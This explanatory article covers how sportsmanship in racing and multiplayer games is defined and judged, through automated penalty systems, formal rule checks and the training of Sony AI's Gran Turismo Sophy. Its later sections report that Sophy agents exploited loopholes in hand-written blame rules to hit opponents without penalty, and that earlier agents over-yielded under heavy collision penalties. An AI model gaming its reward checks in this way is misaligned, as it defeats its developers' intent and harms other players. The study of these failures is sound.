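# Judging sportsmanship and etiquette in racing and multiplayer game agents

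## What counts as sportsmanship, etiquette and griefing in games

Racing etiquette, or sportsmanship, is a loosely defined set of norms for how hard drivers may attack, defend and make contact with others. Other multiplayer games have comparable norms, and their players use the word griefing for deliberately spoiling the game for someone else. Rulebooks cover only some of these norms. Officials, moderators and players enforce the rest, and someone must now also judge the conduct of artificial players in these games.

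In a common simulated racing incident, two cars enter a corner side by side, and the inside car drifts outward and nudges the other, which slides off the track and loses a place. The inside driver may have braked too late and leaned on the other car to get round. The outside driver may have turned in on a car that was already alongside, or both may have driven sensibly and misjudged a small gap.

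The software records exactly where each car was and how fast it was going, but this doesn't settle whether anyone deserves a penalty. Gran Turismo Sport, a PlayStation 4 racing simulation, treats a car as off course once three or more of its tyres are out of bounds. If one car pushes another off the track, this test catches the car that was pushed. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett et al., 2022) describes a similar problem with the data that the game sent to Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that Sony AI trained to compete with expert human players. The data flagged contact between cars but didn't indicate whether anyone deserved a penalty. In October 2021, four copies of Sophy beat four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers in a team match, by 104 points to 52.

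A more advanced program could extract more from the same record, such as who braked first and who was ahead at the turn, but someone would still have to decide which of those facts amount to a foul.

### Coded, written and unwritten rules

In *The Demarcation Problem in Multiplayer Games*, Carter, Gibbs and Arnold sort the rules of online games into three layers. Coded rules are limits built into the software. In the shooting game Team Fortress 2, for example, players cannot shoot their teammates. Formal rules forbid things the software permits, such as using automatic aiming programs in Battlefield 3. A developer or tournament official writes these rules down and can punish players who break them. Informal rules come from the players and cover conduct that neither the code nor any document regulates, such as kill-stealing, which means landing the last blow on an enemy that somebody else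 has worn down and taking the credit.

In a racing game, the physics holds every car to the same braking limits, including those driven by Sony AI's agent, Sophy. Written rules describe the kinds of contact that may draw a penalty. Drivers also have expectations of each other that are harder to define. *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (Sony AI, 2022) explains that a driver may defend a position, but not by making passing impossible or risking a collision. The software lets cars touch, so whether a nudge at a corner is acceptable depends on the written rules and drivers' expectations.

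The game designers Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman drew a similar division, which Johansson and Verhagen describe and criticize in *And Justice for All*. Salen and Zimmerman require a rule to be explicit, unambiguous, fixed, binding, repeatable and common to all players. Johansson and Verhagen observe that the bottom layer of the division, the implicit rules that convey the spirit of the game, has none of these properties. By that standard etiquette does not consist of rules, which suggests that it may be hard to program.

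A player can satisfy two of the layers, the game's design and its user agreement, and still outrage other players. David Myers showed this in the online game City of Heroes with a character named Twixt, in a case retold by Carter and colleagues. Twixt fought in a zone that the developers had built for combat between players, and he pursued the goal they had stated for it. His favourite tactic was to teleport opponents next to computer-controlled drones, which destroyed them at once. Other players despised this as skill-less and repeatedly petitioned the moderators, who did nothing because Twixt had broken neither the game's design nor its user agreement. The players responded by shunning him, abusing him and threatening him with real-life violence. Myers concluded that players rank their unwritten rules above the official ones. One character in one game is weak evidence for such a general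 claim, but it shows that an agent could pass every check based on a game's design and user agreement and still be hated by other players.

Unwritten norms also vary from one game to the next. The developers of EVE Online, a game of space trade and warfare, explicitly permit scamming and theft as long as players use no technical exploit, and many players enjoy the game for that reason. World of Warcraft, by contrast, has a formal rule against stealing. Judging an agent's manners therefore requires specifying the game, and often the community within it.

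### Does fair play end with the rulebook?

Philosophers of sport have argued for decades over whether a game's unwritten norms have any authority. The debate usually starts from Bernard Suits's definition of games in *The Grasshopper* (1978), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) analyzes at length. Suits summarizes playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A player pursues a goal that anyone could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole or crossing a line. Constitutive rules prohibit the more efficient means of reaching that goal, so golfers may not drop the ball in by hand. Players accept these limits because without them there would be no game. In a race, the quickest way past a car may be to shove it aside. A rule against shoving makes drivers find another way to pass, and that challenge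 is much of the reason they race.

Formalists hold that the written rules are the whole of a sport, so conduct within it is right or wrong only according to whether it follows them. Strict formalists add that a player who breaks a rule is no longer playing. A formalist would judge the nudge at the corner only by whether the rules prohibit the contact. If they do not, a complaint about manners has no standing, and by the same reasoning Twixt did nothing wrong. Formalism is appealing for automated judging because a programmer can implement a closed list of prohibitions and players know beforehand what will be penalized.

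Formalism has trouble with ordinary fouls. If breaking a rule ends the game, a false start ends the sprint and a tennis match is over when the first ball lands out. Formalists reply that sports also have regulative rules, which set the penalty for a breach and the way play resumes. Graham McFee objected that a rule's text alone does not show which kind of rule it is. A soccer player who handles the ball to stop a counterattack commits a foul with a known penalty, but if everyone handled the ball all the time, they would be playing a different game. To tell these cases apart, a judge has to look at how players use the rule.

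In "The Ethos of Games" (1981), Fred D'Agostino argued that a game has an ethos, a body of "unofficial, implicit conventions" that determine how its rules apply in concrete circumstances. Basketball players, for example, apply the rules against contact differently in different settings. Amateurs often suspend the offside rule in casual soccer matches. Soccer players also put the ball out of play when somebody needs medical attention, although no written rule requires it. On this view, a racing rule against avoidable contact covers whatever contact drivers and officials have come to treat as avoidable.

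The long-standing objection to D'Agostino is that a convention can be bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a team sport whose players habitually spit at their opponents. A racing equivalent would be an online lobby where everybody barges. Barging is the ethos there, so an agent that learned to barge would be conforming. Some philosophers therefore appeal to the purpose of the sport, as well as its rules and conventions. John Russell's example is an 1887 baseball game between Louisville and Brooklyn. A Louisville player who had just scored obstructed the Brooklyn catcher so that a teammate could score too. The rules then prohibited interference only by base runners, and he was no longer a base runner after crossing home plate. The umpire called the teammate out anyway. His decision stood, and the rulemakers later extended the prohibition to cover such cases. Russell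 argued that baseball tests running, batting, throwing and catching, and that reading the rule literally would have invited a wrestling match.

*Formalism Conventionalized* takes a middle position, defending Suits's definition by adding an account of the conventions that pick out and adapt a game's rules. This keeps rules at the centre philosophically, but it changes little for someone judging an agent, because both this view and D'Agostino's require knowledge that isn't in the rulebook. Formalism fits the coded layer well, but officials who apply the written rules work much more as D'Agostino describes, and occasionally as the umpire of 1887 did.

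The same literature agrees that sportsmanship requires more than following the formal rules. Diana Abad divides it into fairness, equity, good form and the will to win, and warns that these can conflict. Including the will to win explains why a driver who yields to everyone is not a model of sportsmanship, since opponents are owed a contest.

### What stewards do

In racing, stewards interpret the rules. They review incidents, usually on replay, and decide which drivers, if any, to penalise. Wurman and colleagues describe the rules as ambiguous and the stewards' judgements as subjective and dependent on context. Among other things, stewards consider how contact affects the cars immediately afterwards, so a touch that leaves both cars on their lines differs from an equally hard one that sends a car into the grass.

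Stewards allow some contact. Small unintentional touches are fairly common among cars that run within inches of each other, and drivers accept them because nobody knows exactly what an opponent is about to do. If the car ahead brakes a fraction of a second earlier than expected, the driver behind may be unable to avoid it. Hanging back would remove the risk, but Sony AI's developers point out that a driver who always cedes ground to prevent collisions will never win.

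This tolerance does not always extend to the driver behind. If a human brakes a little early for a difficult corner and the following car runs into the back of theirs, the follower is penalized, even though the leader's imprecise driving contributed to the collision. Wurman and colleagues note that this has no counterpart in chess or Go, where a player's weak move never makes the opponent liable to a penalty. An automatic check that finds the cause of a collision would therefore still need to determine which driver was at fault.

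In Gran Turismo, the game engine forces a penalized car to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track until the penalty has been served. A penalized car loses a lot of time this way at the Circuit de la Sarthe, where Sophy and the human team drove cars capable of more than 300 km/h. A shrewd human following a car with a pending penalty may wait and pass when it slows, whereas Sophy kept attacking. Stewards can also issue a warning instead of a penalty, as they did twice to the human drivers at Sarthe in October 2021.

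### Griefing and the dispute over intent

Most shared game worlds have no steward watching. Players complain to a moderator, or to each other, and the complaint is often that somebody is griefing. Much of the scholarship goes back to a 2004 paper by Foo and Koivisto, whose definition Johansson and Verhagen quote. Grief play consists of play styles that disrupt another player's experience, "usually with specific intention". Foo and Koivisto distinguish four kinds:

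- Harassment aims to cause emotional distress, for instance through verbal abuse or stalking.
- Power imposition turns superior strength on other players, as when a veteran kills beginners who have no chance.
- Scamming covers fraudulent trades, broken promises and false identities.
- Greed play is disruption that the player did not specifically intend and from which that player alone benefits.

They count greed play as a subtle form of grief play, so under their definition intent is typical of griefing but not necessary. Later researchers have mostly been stricter. In *Participant Observation of Griefing in a Journey Through World of Warcraft*, Achterbosch, Miller and Vamplew summarize the academic meaning of griefing as an antisocial act by which one player intentionally disrupts another's game and takes pleasure in the result. Players disagree about unintended cases. Achterbosch and colleagues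 cite a survey that asked about mob camping, which means killing the same enemies each time they reappear, so that others who need them go without. Of the respondents, 14.6 percent called it griefing, 35.7 percent said it was not, and the rest said it sometimes is.

Interviews with players in Taiwan cast further doubt on the requirement that griefing be intentional. In *The 'White-eyed' Player Culture*, Lin and Sun (2005) interviewed 53 people about "white-eyed" players, a local label for someone who looks without seeing. They found a small group of proud, organized griefers, but most of the offending came from ordinary players who caused grief occasionally, were barely aware of it, and blamed others for the same conduct. Some interviewees used bots, programs that play in a person's place, and condemned other players for doing so. Many players on discussion boards held that a white-eyed player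 must be ignorant, and that someone who understands the situation and offends anyway is a "bad guy" or a hypocrite. This is nearly the reverse of the academic definition, which requires intent. However, the Taiwanese label is broader than griefing and includes beginners' clumsiness, so the disagreement is partly about what the words mean.

In League of Legends, a game between two teams of five, the developer Riot Games punished a player who was clearly trying to win. *I Predict a Riot* (Donaldson, 2017) describes how the player, known as AdellaideSkyhart, regularly signed up for the support position, which by custom guards a particular teammate. AdellaideSkyhart instead roamed enemy territory, stealing resources and upsetting the opponents' plans. Riot suspended the account and threatened a permanent ban, citing the player's refusal to work with teammates and the negative effect on many people,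 but not an intention to disrupt. The written rules supported either verdict, because they listed departing from the customary strategy as acceptable and neglecting the team aspect of the game as an offence. Donaldson classes the conduct as greed play, which stretches the term a little, since a win would have gone to the whole team.

These disputes confuse whether an act spoiled the game for others with whether the player meant to spoil it. A judge can separate the two. The terms are clearer if "griefing" refers only to play meant to spoil the game, often without breaking a coded rule, and "greed play" refers to disruption that is a by-product of pursuing something else. Greed play may still deserve a sanction.

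### Reward, imitation and the agent that needs wood

A moderator can ask a human player what they were trying to do. For an artificial agent, the closest substitute is to look at how its developers trained it. Training produces a policy, the learned rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Sophy's policy takes in the track ahead, the motion of its own car, and the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and it outputs a command for steering and for throttle or brake ten times a second.

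Reinforcement learning is one way to produce a policy. Developers write a reward function, a formula that scores each moment of play, and the agent practises by trial and error. Training gradually shifts the policy towards actions that raise the total score over time, including those whose benefit comes later. Sophy's main reward was the distance it had advanced along the centre line of the track since the previous observation, with deductions for faults such as leaving the course or hitting a wall. This method encourages courtesy only where discourtesy lowers the score, so Sophy's developers added penalties for collisions.

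The alternative is imitation learning, which doesn't require anyone to write a formula for good play. Developers collect demonstrations, which are recordings of human play that pair each situation with the action the human took, and adjust the policy until its choices match. The recordings include both courtesy and fouls, and the basic method cannot separate them.

In a shared building game where the software lets anyone dismantle anything, an agent rewarded for each unit of wood it collects might take apart another player's house because the house is closer than the forest. The agent gets no reward for the owner's distress, so this is not griefing under the strict definition. Under Foo and Koivisto's definition, it is greed play because the agent disrupts someone's game without specifically intending to, and only the agent gains.

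That definition has a weakness. If the story changes so that the wood goes into a wall protecting the whole village, the agent is no longer the sole beneficiary, so the act no longer counts as greed play, although the owner has lost just as much. In their list of the four kinds, Johansson and Verhagen describe greed play as pursuing victory within the operational rules with no regard for the spirit of the game. That wording handles both versions of the story better because it depends on what the agent ignored, not on who profited.

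An observer without access to the reward function could test the innocent explanation, that the agent needed wood, by placing trees with the same amount of wood beside the house and running the agent again. If it cuts down the trees, the need for wood probably explains the earlier demolition. If it walks past them to the house, there is another explanation, though it might just be a habit left over from training.

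An agent trained by imitation may also pull down houses because some of its demonstrators did, perhaps to make the owners miserable. The agent then copies griefers without aiming to upset anyone or needing the wood. The three cases look the same to the owner, but the difference matters to the developers because an agent that pulls down houses for wood needs a different reward function, while one that copies vandals needs different training recordings.

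## Turning unwritten racing norms into checks a computer can run

To check a racing norm automatically, a programmer needs a rule check, which is a formula over the cars' recorded positions and speeds that is true when a driver has broken the norm. Some norms are easy to translate, such as the Formula 1 rule that a driver has left the track when no part of the car is touching it, which a program can test directly. Norms about attack and defence are harder because they concern which driver had a right to a piece of road. Racing officials have written down some of these rights, partly in terms of distances that a computer can measure.

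### When an overtaking driver has a right to room

In 2022, Formula 1 drivers asked for clarity about how stewards would interpret the rules. The sport's governing body, the FIA, responded with guidelines, and the latest public version is the FIA's *Driving Standards Guidelines* (2026), dated 26 February. An overtaking driver who meets its criteria has priority in a corner, and the defending driver must then avoid hitting the other car or forcing it off. The criteria depend on where the cars are at the apex, roughly the point where a car comes closest to the inside edge of the corner:

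- On the inside, the overtaking car needs its front axle at least level with the other car's mirror, both before the apex and at it.
- On the outside, the overtaking car needs its front axle ahead of the other car's front axle at the apex. Its right to room then extends to the exit of the corner.

In Formula 1, an attacker on the inside needs less overlap to earn the right to room than one on the outside. Having the front axle level with the other car's mirror at the apex is enough on the inside but too little on the outside, where overlap is measured against the other car's front axle, well ahead of its mirrors. A program with access to a game's data could compute the overlap, but it would first have to establish which car was overtaking. When an inside car drifts outward and nudges the car beside it, the outside driver may have had no right to room if that driver was the one attacking.

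The other criteria are harder to compute. The overtaking driver must keep the car under control and be able to complete the move within track limits. An attacker on the inside must not have "dived in" and must have taken a line that the stewards consider reasonable. The FIA warns that a locked wheel or a small steering correction doesn't necessarily mean the driver lost control, since the driver may have been trying to avoid a collision. Even the apex can vary with the racing line, and some long curves have several apexes or no clear one.

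On straights, a driver may change direction only once to defend a position. A driver who defends away from the racing line and then moves back towards it should leave at least one car's width at the edge of the track on the approach to the corner. Once the defending car begins to slow for the corner, it may change direction only to follow the racing line. The FIA may tolerate moves to break a pursuer's slipstream if the pursuer is a safe distance behind.

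The FIA (2026) released the guidelines in March and described them as having "no regulatory value". Stewards still decide under the regulations, but the guidelines list ten questions for them about how an incident developed. A program could use a car's recorded data to answer some of these, such as whether a driver released the brakes to gain priority. It would struggle with others, such as what each driver could reasonably see or anticipate.

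Some of the simplest checks also require judgement. A driver who leaves the track normally receives a strike, unless the stewards decide that another car forced the driver off. Under a yellow flag, which warns of danger ahead, the FIA says a driver can show compliance by taking at least 5 percent longer through the flagged section than on comparable earlier laps, or 15 percent under a double flag. The FIA calls this only one way to show compliance, so a program that penalized every driver who missed these thresholds would be stricter than the guidelines.

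The FIA also treats whether a driver committed a foul and how serious it was as separate questions. It adds penalty points to a race penalty only when the conduct was dangerous, reckless or apparently deliberate. It wants the same guidelines applied to junior drivers but with less tolerance, because their inexperience makes accidents more likely. A threshold tuned on Formula 1 decisions would therefore be too lenient for a junior series.

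### Two norms as formulas

Huang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play in the Fast Lane*, turned two defensive norms into formulas. They consider two cars, a defender in front and an attacker behind. For each car, d is the distance travelled along the centre line of the track and e is the sideways distance from that line, positive on one side and negative on the other. The superscripts D and A stand for defender and attacker, and W is the width of a car. Both norms rest on a function called Block, which equals 1 when the following holds and 0 otherwise:

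dᴰ > dᴬ and |eᴰ − eᴬ| ≤ W

This means the defender is ahead and the cars' centres are at most one car's width apart sideways. On a straight, the attacker would have to change line to get past.

The one-motion rule allows a defender to move across and block only once. The defender breaks it if there are four moments, in order, at which

Block(t₁) = 0, Block(t₂) = 1, Block(t₃) = 0, Block(t₄) = 1

The attacker's path is open, then closed, then open and then closed again.

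The enough-space rule protects an attacker who is passing along the edge of the track. With v for speed and R for the width of the track, the defender breaks this rule if there are two moments, in order, at which

Block(t₁) = 0, vᴬ(t₁) − vᴰ(t₁) > Δv, R/2 − |eᴬ(t₁)| ≤ W, Block(t₂) = 1

At the first moment, the path is open, the attacker is faster by more than a threshold Δv, and the centre of the attacker's car is within one car's width of the edge. At the second moment, the path is closed.

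Small differences in the chosen numbers can determine whether the rule protects an attacker. Huang and colleagues used a track 5.8 metres wide, cars 1.8 metres wide and a speed threshold of 1.5 metres per second. With those values, the rule protects an attacker only if the middle of its car is at least 1.1 metres from the track's centre line. In their simulations, each car aims for a line 1 metre from the centre line, so an attacker that follows its intended line exactly is 10 centimetres too close to the centre to be protected.

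Both formulas are also cruder than the FIA's wording. They make no exception for a defender who is following the racing line, or for one so far ahead that moving across hinders nobody. Huang and colleagues applied the formulas to six seconds of driving at a time. If the one-motion formula were applied to a whole race, two legitimate blocks on different laps would count as an offence.

### A defender who never moves

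The one-motion formula has a more serious flaw, which Huang and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose two cars, each 2 metres wide, are on a straight and the defender stays ahead. The table gives their sideways positions in metres at four moments, with positive numbers to the left of the centre line. In one case the defender swerves to cover the attacker, and in the other the defender holds one line while the attacker weaves.

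| Moment | Swerving defender | Its attacker | Straight-driving defender | Its attacker | Gap in both cases | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | +1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1 |

The swerving defender moves left to cover the attacker, then follows when the attacker switches to the right. Block goes 0, 1, 0, 1, so the defender has broken the rule, and a steward would probably agree. The straight-driving defender stays on its line while the attacker pulls in behind, pulls out and pulls in again. The gaps between the cars are the same, so this defender has also broken the rule under the formula. Huang and colleagues explain the rule as a ban on moving sideways to block twice, but their formula depends only on the cars' relative position, not on which car moved.

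An attacker could exploit this to get an innocent rival penalized. The formula can also miss a guilty defender. If the attacker stays on the centre line while the defender swings between 1.5 metres left and 1.5 metres right, the gap never exceeds the width of a car. Block therefore stays at 1, and the formula registers no offence no matter how often the defender changes direction.

A partial fix is to check whether the defender's movement alone would have closed the path. Each time Block changes from 0 to 1, the program would compare the defender's new position with the attacker's old one, and count a block only if they are within one car's width of each other. It would count both blocks by the swerving defender, because the distance is 0 each time, and none by the straight-driving defender, because the distance is 3 metres. To catch a defender who swings back and forth in front of an attacker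 on a steady line, the program would also have to count the defender's own changes of direction, which is how the FIA words its rule.

### What simulated drivers did with the rules

Huang and colleagues built their two checks into a planner that drives both cars. Many planners improve a path by small adjustments, but a yes-or-no rule gives them little guidance because it penalizes a slight violation as much as a flagrant one. So Huang and colleagues split the planning into two levels. At the upper level, the cars take turns choosing whether to aim left or right of the centre line, and the planner searches for good choices by simulating many sequences to the end. At the lower level, it turns each sequence into drivable paths, adjusting each car's path to the other's until both paths stop changing.

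The planner then scores the defender as 1.1 times the defender's progress minus the attacker's progress, with 15 deducted for breaking a rule. The attacker's score rewards progress in the same way but doesn't directly increase when the defender commits a foul. The simulated attacker therefore has little reason to weave to get the defender charged with a foul, so the simulations are a poor test of that flaw.

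They ran the planner from 50 random starting states on a straight and 50 in a corner, varying which drivers knew the rules. A defender who doesn't know the rules plans without the deduction, and an attacker who doesn't know them expects the defender to plan that way. The results below are for runs with both rules in force. A negative lead means the attacker finished behind.

| Who knows the rules | Attacker's average lead, straight | Attacker's average lead, corner | Defender's violation rate, straight | Defender's violation rate, corner |
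|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither driver | −2.10 m | −1.96 m | 18% | 28% |
| Both drivers | 4.78 m | 3.20 m | 0% | 0% |
| Attacker only | −2.10 m | −1.96 m | 94% | 88% |
| Defender only | −0.52 m | −0.54 m | 0% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues label the violation rate a percentage of frames. It is more likely a percentage of the 50 runs, because their formulas give one verdict per run and every rate they report is a multiple of 2 percent.

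On average, the attacker got past only when both drivers knew the rules. When only the defender knew and followed them, the attacker expected endless blocking and gave up. This was clearest with only the one-motion rule in force, when the attacker finished 2.10 metres behind on the straight, exactly as it did when neither driver knew the rule. The enough-space rule helped attackers who didn't know it somewhat more, because they could benefit by accident if they stayed in their lane.

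A defender's violation rate also depends heavily on the opponent. On the straight, a defender who ignored the rules broke them in 18 percent of cases against an attacker who didn't know the rules and in 94 percent against one who knew them. The informed attacker tried a second move, which the defender had to block illegally. A low rate may therefore mean only that the driver's opponents didn't create situations that would lead to a violation.

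The zeros show that the planner can satisfy the formulas, but not that a steward would call the driving fair. Huang and colleagues also conclude that such rules are necessary for fair competition, because even a faster attacker could not pass a defender who was free to block. However, blocking was unusually easy on their track, which was only about three cars wide and gave each car just two lines to choose from.

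### Automatic penalties for human players

Online racing games have applied cruder automated checks to human players for years, because races produce far more contacts than stewards could review. These checks differ mainly in whether they try to work out who caused a collision.

The racing simulation iRacing scores incidents automatically under its *Official Sporting Code* (2025). On a paved track, a driver gets one incident point for putting wheels off the racing surface, two for losing control or hitting an object, and four for heavy contact with another driver. Light contact is recorded but adds no points. On dirt, heavy contact adds only two points. This lower number builds a convention among drivers into the code, because, as Leone explains in *iRacing 101* (2024), drivers on dirt often accept contact as part of the racing.

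iRacing gives points to every driver involved in a contact and states that its software could not determine fault. If somebody files a protest about deliberate wrecking, human officials deal with it, and the points don't decide the outcome. However, a race series may remove a driver who reaches a limit, such as 17 points. Points also lower the driver's Safety Rating, which compares incidents with the number of corners completed and helps determine which races the driver may enter. Leone notes that if two cars touch lightly and one of them has a heavy collision moments later, the other driver's total rises too.

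eNASCAR (2025) describes a limit for road courses under which a driver must make a slow trip through the pit lane after 20 points and again after every further 10. Drivers opposed it because contact with another car counts towards the total no matter who causes it, so five heavy contacts caused entirely by others would be enough for the first penalty. eNASCAR adds that similar limits on iRacing have reduced off-track driving and encouraged cleaner races.

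Kazunori Yamauchi, the creator of Gran Turismo, took a similar position before the release of Gran Turismo Sport. Palumbo quotes him in *Yamauchi Has A Solution To Enforce Etiquette in GT Sport’s Online Racing*, where he argued that a computer can hardly judge who caused a crash, however much physics data it has, so the system must treat both drivers as at fault. The result was a sportsmanship rating. The official manual for the current game, Gran Turismo 7, describes six grades from E to S, with every player starting at B. Players earn points for completing sections of a race without incident and lose them for collisions and similar faults. A poor grade also prevents a player's separate speed rating from rising.

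When *Gran Turismo Sport* launched, Kotaku Australia reported that players lost sportsmanship points when someone else hit them. Gamepressure's guide to the game pointed out that a player could reach the top grade quite easily by finishing many races in last place, away from the other cars. Such a player would lack the will to win, which Abad counts as part of sportsmanship.

Polyphony Digital, the studio behind Gran Turismo, repeatedly revised the game's time penalties. Under an official notice in July 2018, light contact would no longer bring penalties, and highly rated drivers would no longer face stricter criteria, which had been the opposite of the FIA's policy of being stricter with juniors. According to GTPlanet's *GT Sport’s Penalty System is “Not Adequate Yet”, Says Kazunori Yamauchi*, the penalty system came to take into account what happened after contact but heavily favoured the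 following car. Players learned to tap the car in front and then steer into a barrier so that their opponent got a time penalty. Yamauchi conceded that the system was inadequate and said a judge has to know what happened before and after contact. He thought some cases might always need a person to make the final judgement.

Complaints continued with Gran Turismo 7. A year after its release, TechRadar's *A year on, Gran Turismo 7’s penalty system is still fundamentally broken* described a case in which a car hit the reviewer's from behind at a chicane and pushed it into the car ahead, which spun off. The reviewer received a three-second penalty, and the driver behind him received none. One player's account cannot show how common such errors are, but the mechanism is clear enough. The reviewer did hit the car ahead, but only because the driver behind had hit him.

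### A neural network as judge

Turn 10 Studios, the developer of Forza Motorsport, tried to directly identify the driver at fault. In an earlier game, its designers wrote simple rules for assigning fault, but a rule that worked in some situations gave wrong answers in others. The studio replaced these rules with a neural network that learns from incidents in which people have marked who was at fault (Turn 10 Studios, *In the Garage*, 2024).

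The network receives data covering about seven seconds before the first contact and seven after it, at 12 readings per second. The data include the cars' positions, directions and speeds, the drivers' steering, throttle and braking, and the best speed for that part of the track. The first version lacked the point of impact, so the developers had difficulty picking out and correcting rear-end collisions. If the network finds a driver at fault, the game adds time to that driver's race result. As of September 2024, the penalty depended mainly on the difference in speed at impact, but also on whether the victim lost a place and whether the offender was going too fast for that part of the track.

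Turn 10 estimated that the network's decisions were 80 percent accurate at launch in October 2023 and about 89 percent accurate a year later. At launch, about 4 collisions in 100 led to a penalty for an innocent driver. By March 2024, as many as 10 in 100 did, although overall accuracy had improved, and players protested loudly. If the penalty and accuracy figures count the same collisions, roughly 16 of the 20 errors per 100 at launch let guilty drivers off, and players evidently minded those errors less. After the protests, Turn 10 made undeserved penalties its main priority, and by September 2024 they were at their lowest rate yet.

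The best-known complaint came from drivers penalized four seconds or more after another driver hit them from behind. Forza's *A Message to the Motorsport Community* (2024) acknowledged the problem in May. The separate check for leaving the track had a similar gap, because it compared a car's speed with that of the game's best computer driver and ignored any collision that had pushed the car off.

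The accuracy figures measure only agreement with the studio's own view of each incident, and until late 2024 one employee did most of the labelling. The studio had written etiquette guidelines for assigning fault but had never published them, so players could not read the standard the network was trained to apply. Forza sometimes recorded more than a million collisions in a day, and an 11 percent error rate means about 110,000 wrong decisions per million.

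### Charging everyone or finding fault

These systems use either no-fault penalties, which apply to everyone involved in a contact, or fault-based penalties, which apply only to the player judged to have caused it. Developers still disagree about which is better. Box This Lap's *Assetto Corsa EVO Safety Rating Explained* reports that the developer Kunos is now trying to assign responsibility in its own simulation, and that critics often object to iRacing penalizing everyone involved.

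In *Safety Ratings*, Kaemmer (2010) defended iRacing's no-fault counting. He argued that all the drivers in almost any collision share some responsibility, and that one who was only five percent at fault might still have avoided it. Accidents in which a driver is entirely blameless are rare and shouldn't affect the rating in the long run. Real racing is similar, since owners pay for their own repairs whoever caused the damage. A no-fault penalty also gives both drivers a reason to avoid contact, while a fault-based penalty can tempt a driver to let a collision happen if they expect the other driver to be blamed.

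Bad luck averages out only if drivers suffer other people's mistakes at the same rate. Suppose one driver causes 2 contacts per 1,000 corners and is the victim of 1, while another causes 1 and is the victim of 3. If fault is ignored, their totals are 3 and 4, so the more careful driver looks worse, and more races at those rates will not correct the ranking.

Data from iRacing suggest that exposure does differ. Wererat Games' *Analysis of iRacing Race Summary and Lap Data* (2020) found that drivers who qualified in the top five were significantly less likely than others to be involved in contact, while those who qualified five or more places better than expected were more likely to be. It also found that most drivers seldom touch anyone, but a minority do so repeatedly. This fits Kaemmer's view that habitual contact reflects how somebody drives, although some of that minority may race in worse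 traffic.

An artificial driver fast enough to start at the front could collect few no-fault points without being especially considerate. A fair comparison would give it the same starting positions and opponents as the human drivers. It would also record how often the driver tried to overtake, so that avoiding overtaking was not mistaken for good etiquette. A fault-based count needs less adjustment for traffic, but it depends on how well the judge assigns fault. The developers would need to know separately how often the judge blames innocent drivers and how often it clears guilty ones, because overall accuracy can rise while more innocent players are penalized, as happened in Forza.

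## How Gran Turismo Sophy was penalized for collisions

Like iRacing and Forza, Sophy's developers at Sony AI had to choose whether to penalize every collision or only those the driver caused. The choice mattered more for Sophy because it began by driving at random and learned to race from its reward function, whereas the people a racing game penalizes already know roughly how to race. The team first tried a no-fault penalty, then several fault-based ones, and finally combined the two approaches.

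Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes sportsmanship as the project's hardest problem. Alisa Devlic, one of the researchers, recalls in it that the team had neither precisely defined rules nor a dataset to learn from.

### Early agents that gave way

The agents used in the first tests against expert players at Polyphony Digital had trained with a no-fault penalty. Sony AI reports that they were sometimes too cautious, braking when other cars were close and giving way when opponents approached. A rival could have exploited this by driving at them.

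To show the effect of collision penalties more clearly, the developers trained an agent with very large ones. When it raced human players or the game's built-in AI, it pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove on alone.

Pulling over was a sensible response to that reward function. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fighting for a corner gains an agent 20 points on average but carries a 5 percent chance of contact, which is penalized no matter who is to blame. If the penalty is 100 points, the average loss from contact is 5 points, so the agent should fight. If the penalty is 1,000 points, the average loss is 50, so it should let the other car go.

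The chance of contact matters as much as the size of the penalty. A more skilful agent that touches another car in only 1 percent of such corners would lose 10 points on average even at the higher penalty, so it should fight for the corner. An agent surrounded by reckless drivers, with a 30 percent chance of contact, would lose 30 points on average at the lower penalty, so it should keep away. Both effects appeared later in Sophy's training.

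### Blame rules with loopholes

The developers next tried to penalize Sophy only for collisions it caused, so that other drivers couldn't bully it off the road. They considered training a classifier on labelled collisions to predict which car, if any, was to blame. Turn 10 later built one for Forza, but Sony AI had too few labelled collisions, so its developers wrote rules by hand, based on their limited data and conversations with esports stewards.

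All the variations eventually failed because the agents found situations where they could hit an opponent without triggering the penalty. Wurman and colleagues add that stewards and test drivers judged the agents much too aggressive as the team tried to model blame more accurately.

Neither account describes the discarded rules in detail, but a loophole could arise if, for example, a rule penalized whichever car was behind at the moment of contact. An agent running alongside a rival could edge ahead, steer into the other car and gain a place without a penalty. If the programmer then added a penalty for sideways contact, the agent might learn that it could still brake sharply in front of a following car without being penalized.

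Human players of Gran Turismo Sport found tricks like this too, but an agent can search for them much longer. Sophy accumulated more than 45,000 hours of driving just learning to lap a track alone.

Just over a week before Sophy's first public event on 2 July 2021, the team raced its latest agents against some of Polyphony Digital's best players. The agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked too aggressively when others tried to pass. The testers warned that agents like these would be thrown out of the real event.

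Judging from their training, the agents learned to crash because crashing raised their score. This is a narrower description than the one in Sony AI's retrospective, which says they crashed "on purpose". The reward function did not reward them for upsetting anyone, so the crashing was closer to greed play than to griefing.

Training an agent to race in traffic took between 7 and 12 days on 21 machines, so the team had time for little more than one round of training. The main change was a reward function that combined a small penalty for any contact with larger penalties for clear fouls. In the July event, the agents received two collision infractions and a warning, while the human drivers received one infraction.

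### What each kind of contact cost

Ten times a second, a program compared Sophy's situation with the previous observation and scored the change. Wurman and colleagues define three collision penalties, which in simplified notation are:

Any-collision penalty = −max cᵢ

Rear-end penalty = −Σ cᵢ · Aheadᵢ · |v − vᵢ|²

Unsporting-collision penalty = −max uᵢ

The maximum and the sum run over all opponents. For opponent i, cᵢ is 1 if that car is in contact with Sophy and 0 otherwise, and Aheadᵢ is 1 if it is further along the track than Sophy and 0 otherwise. The velocities of Sophy and the opponent are v and vᵢ. The last term, uᵢ, is 1 if the contact counts as unsporting.

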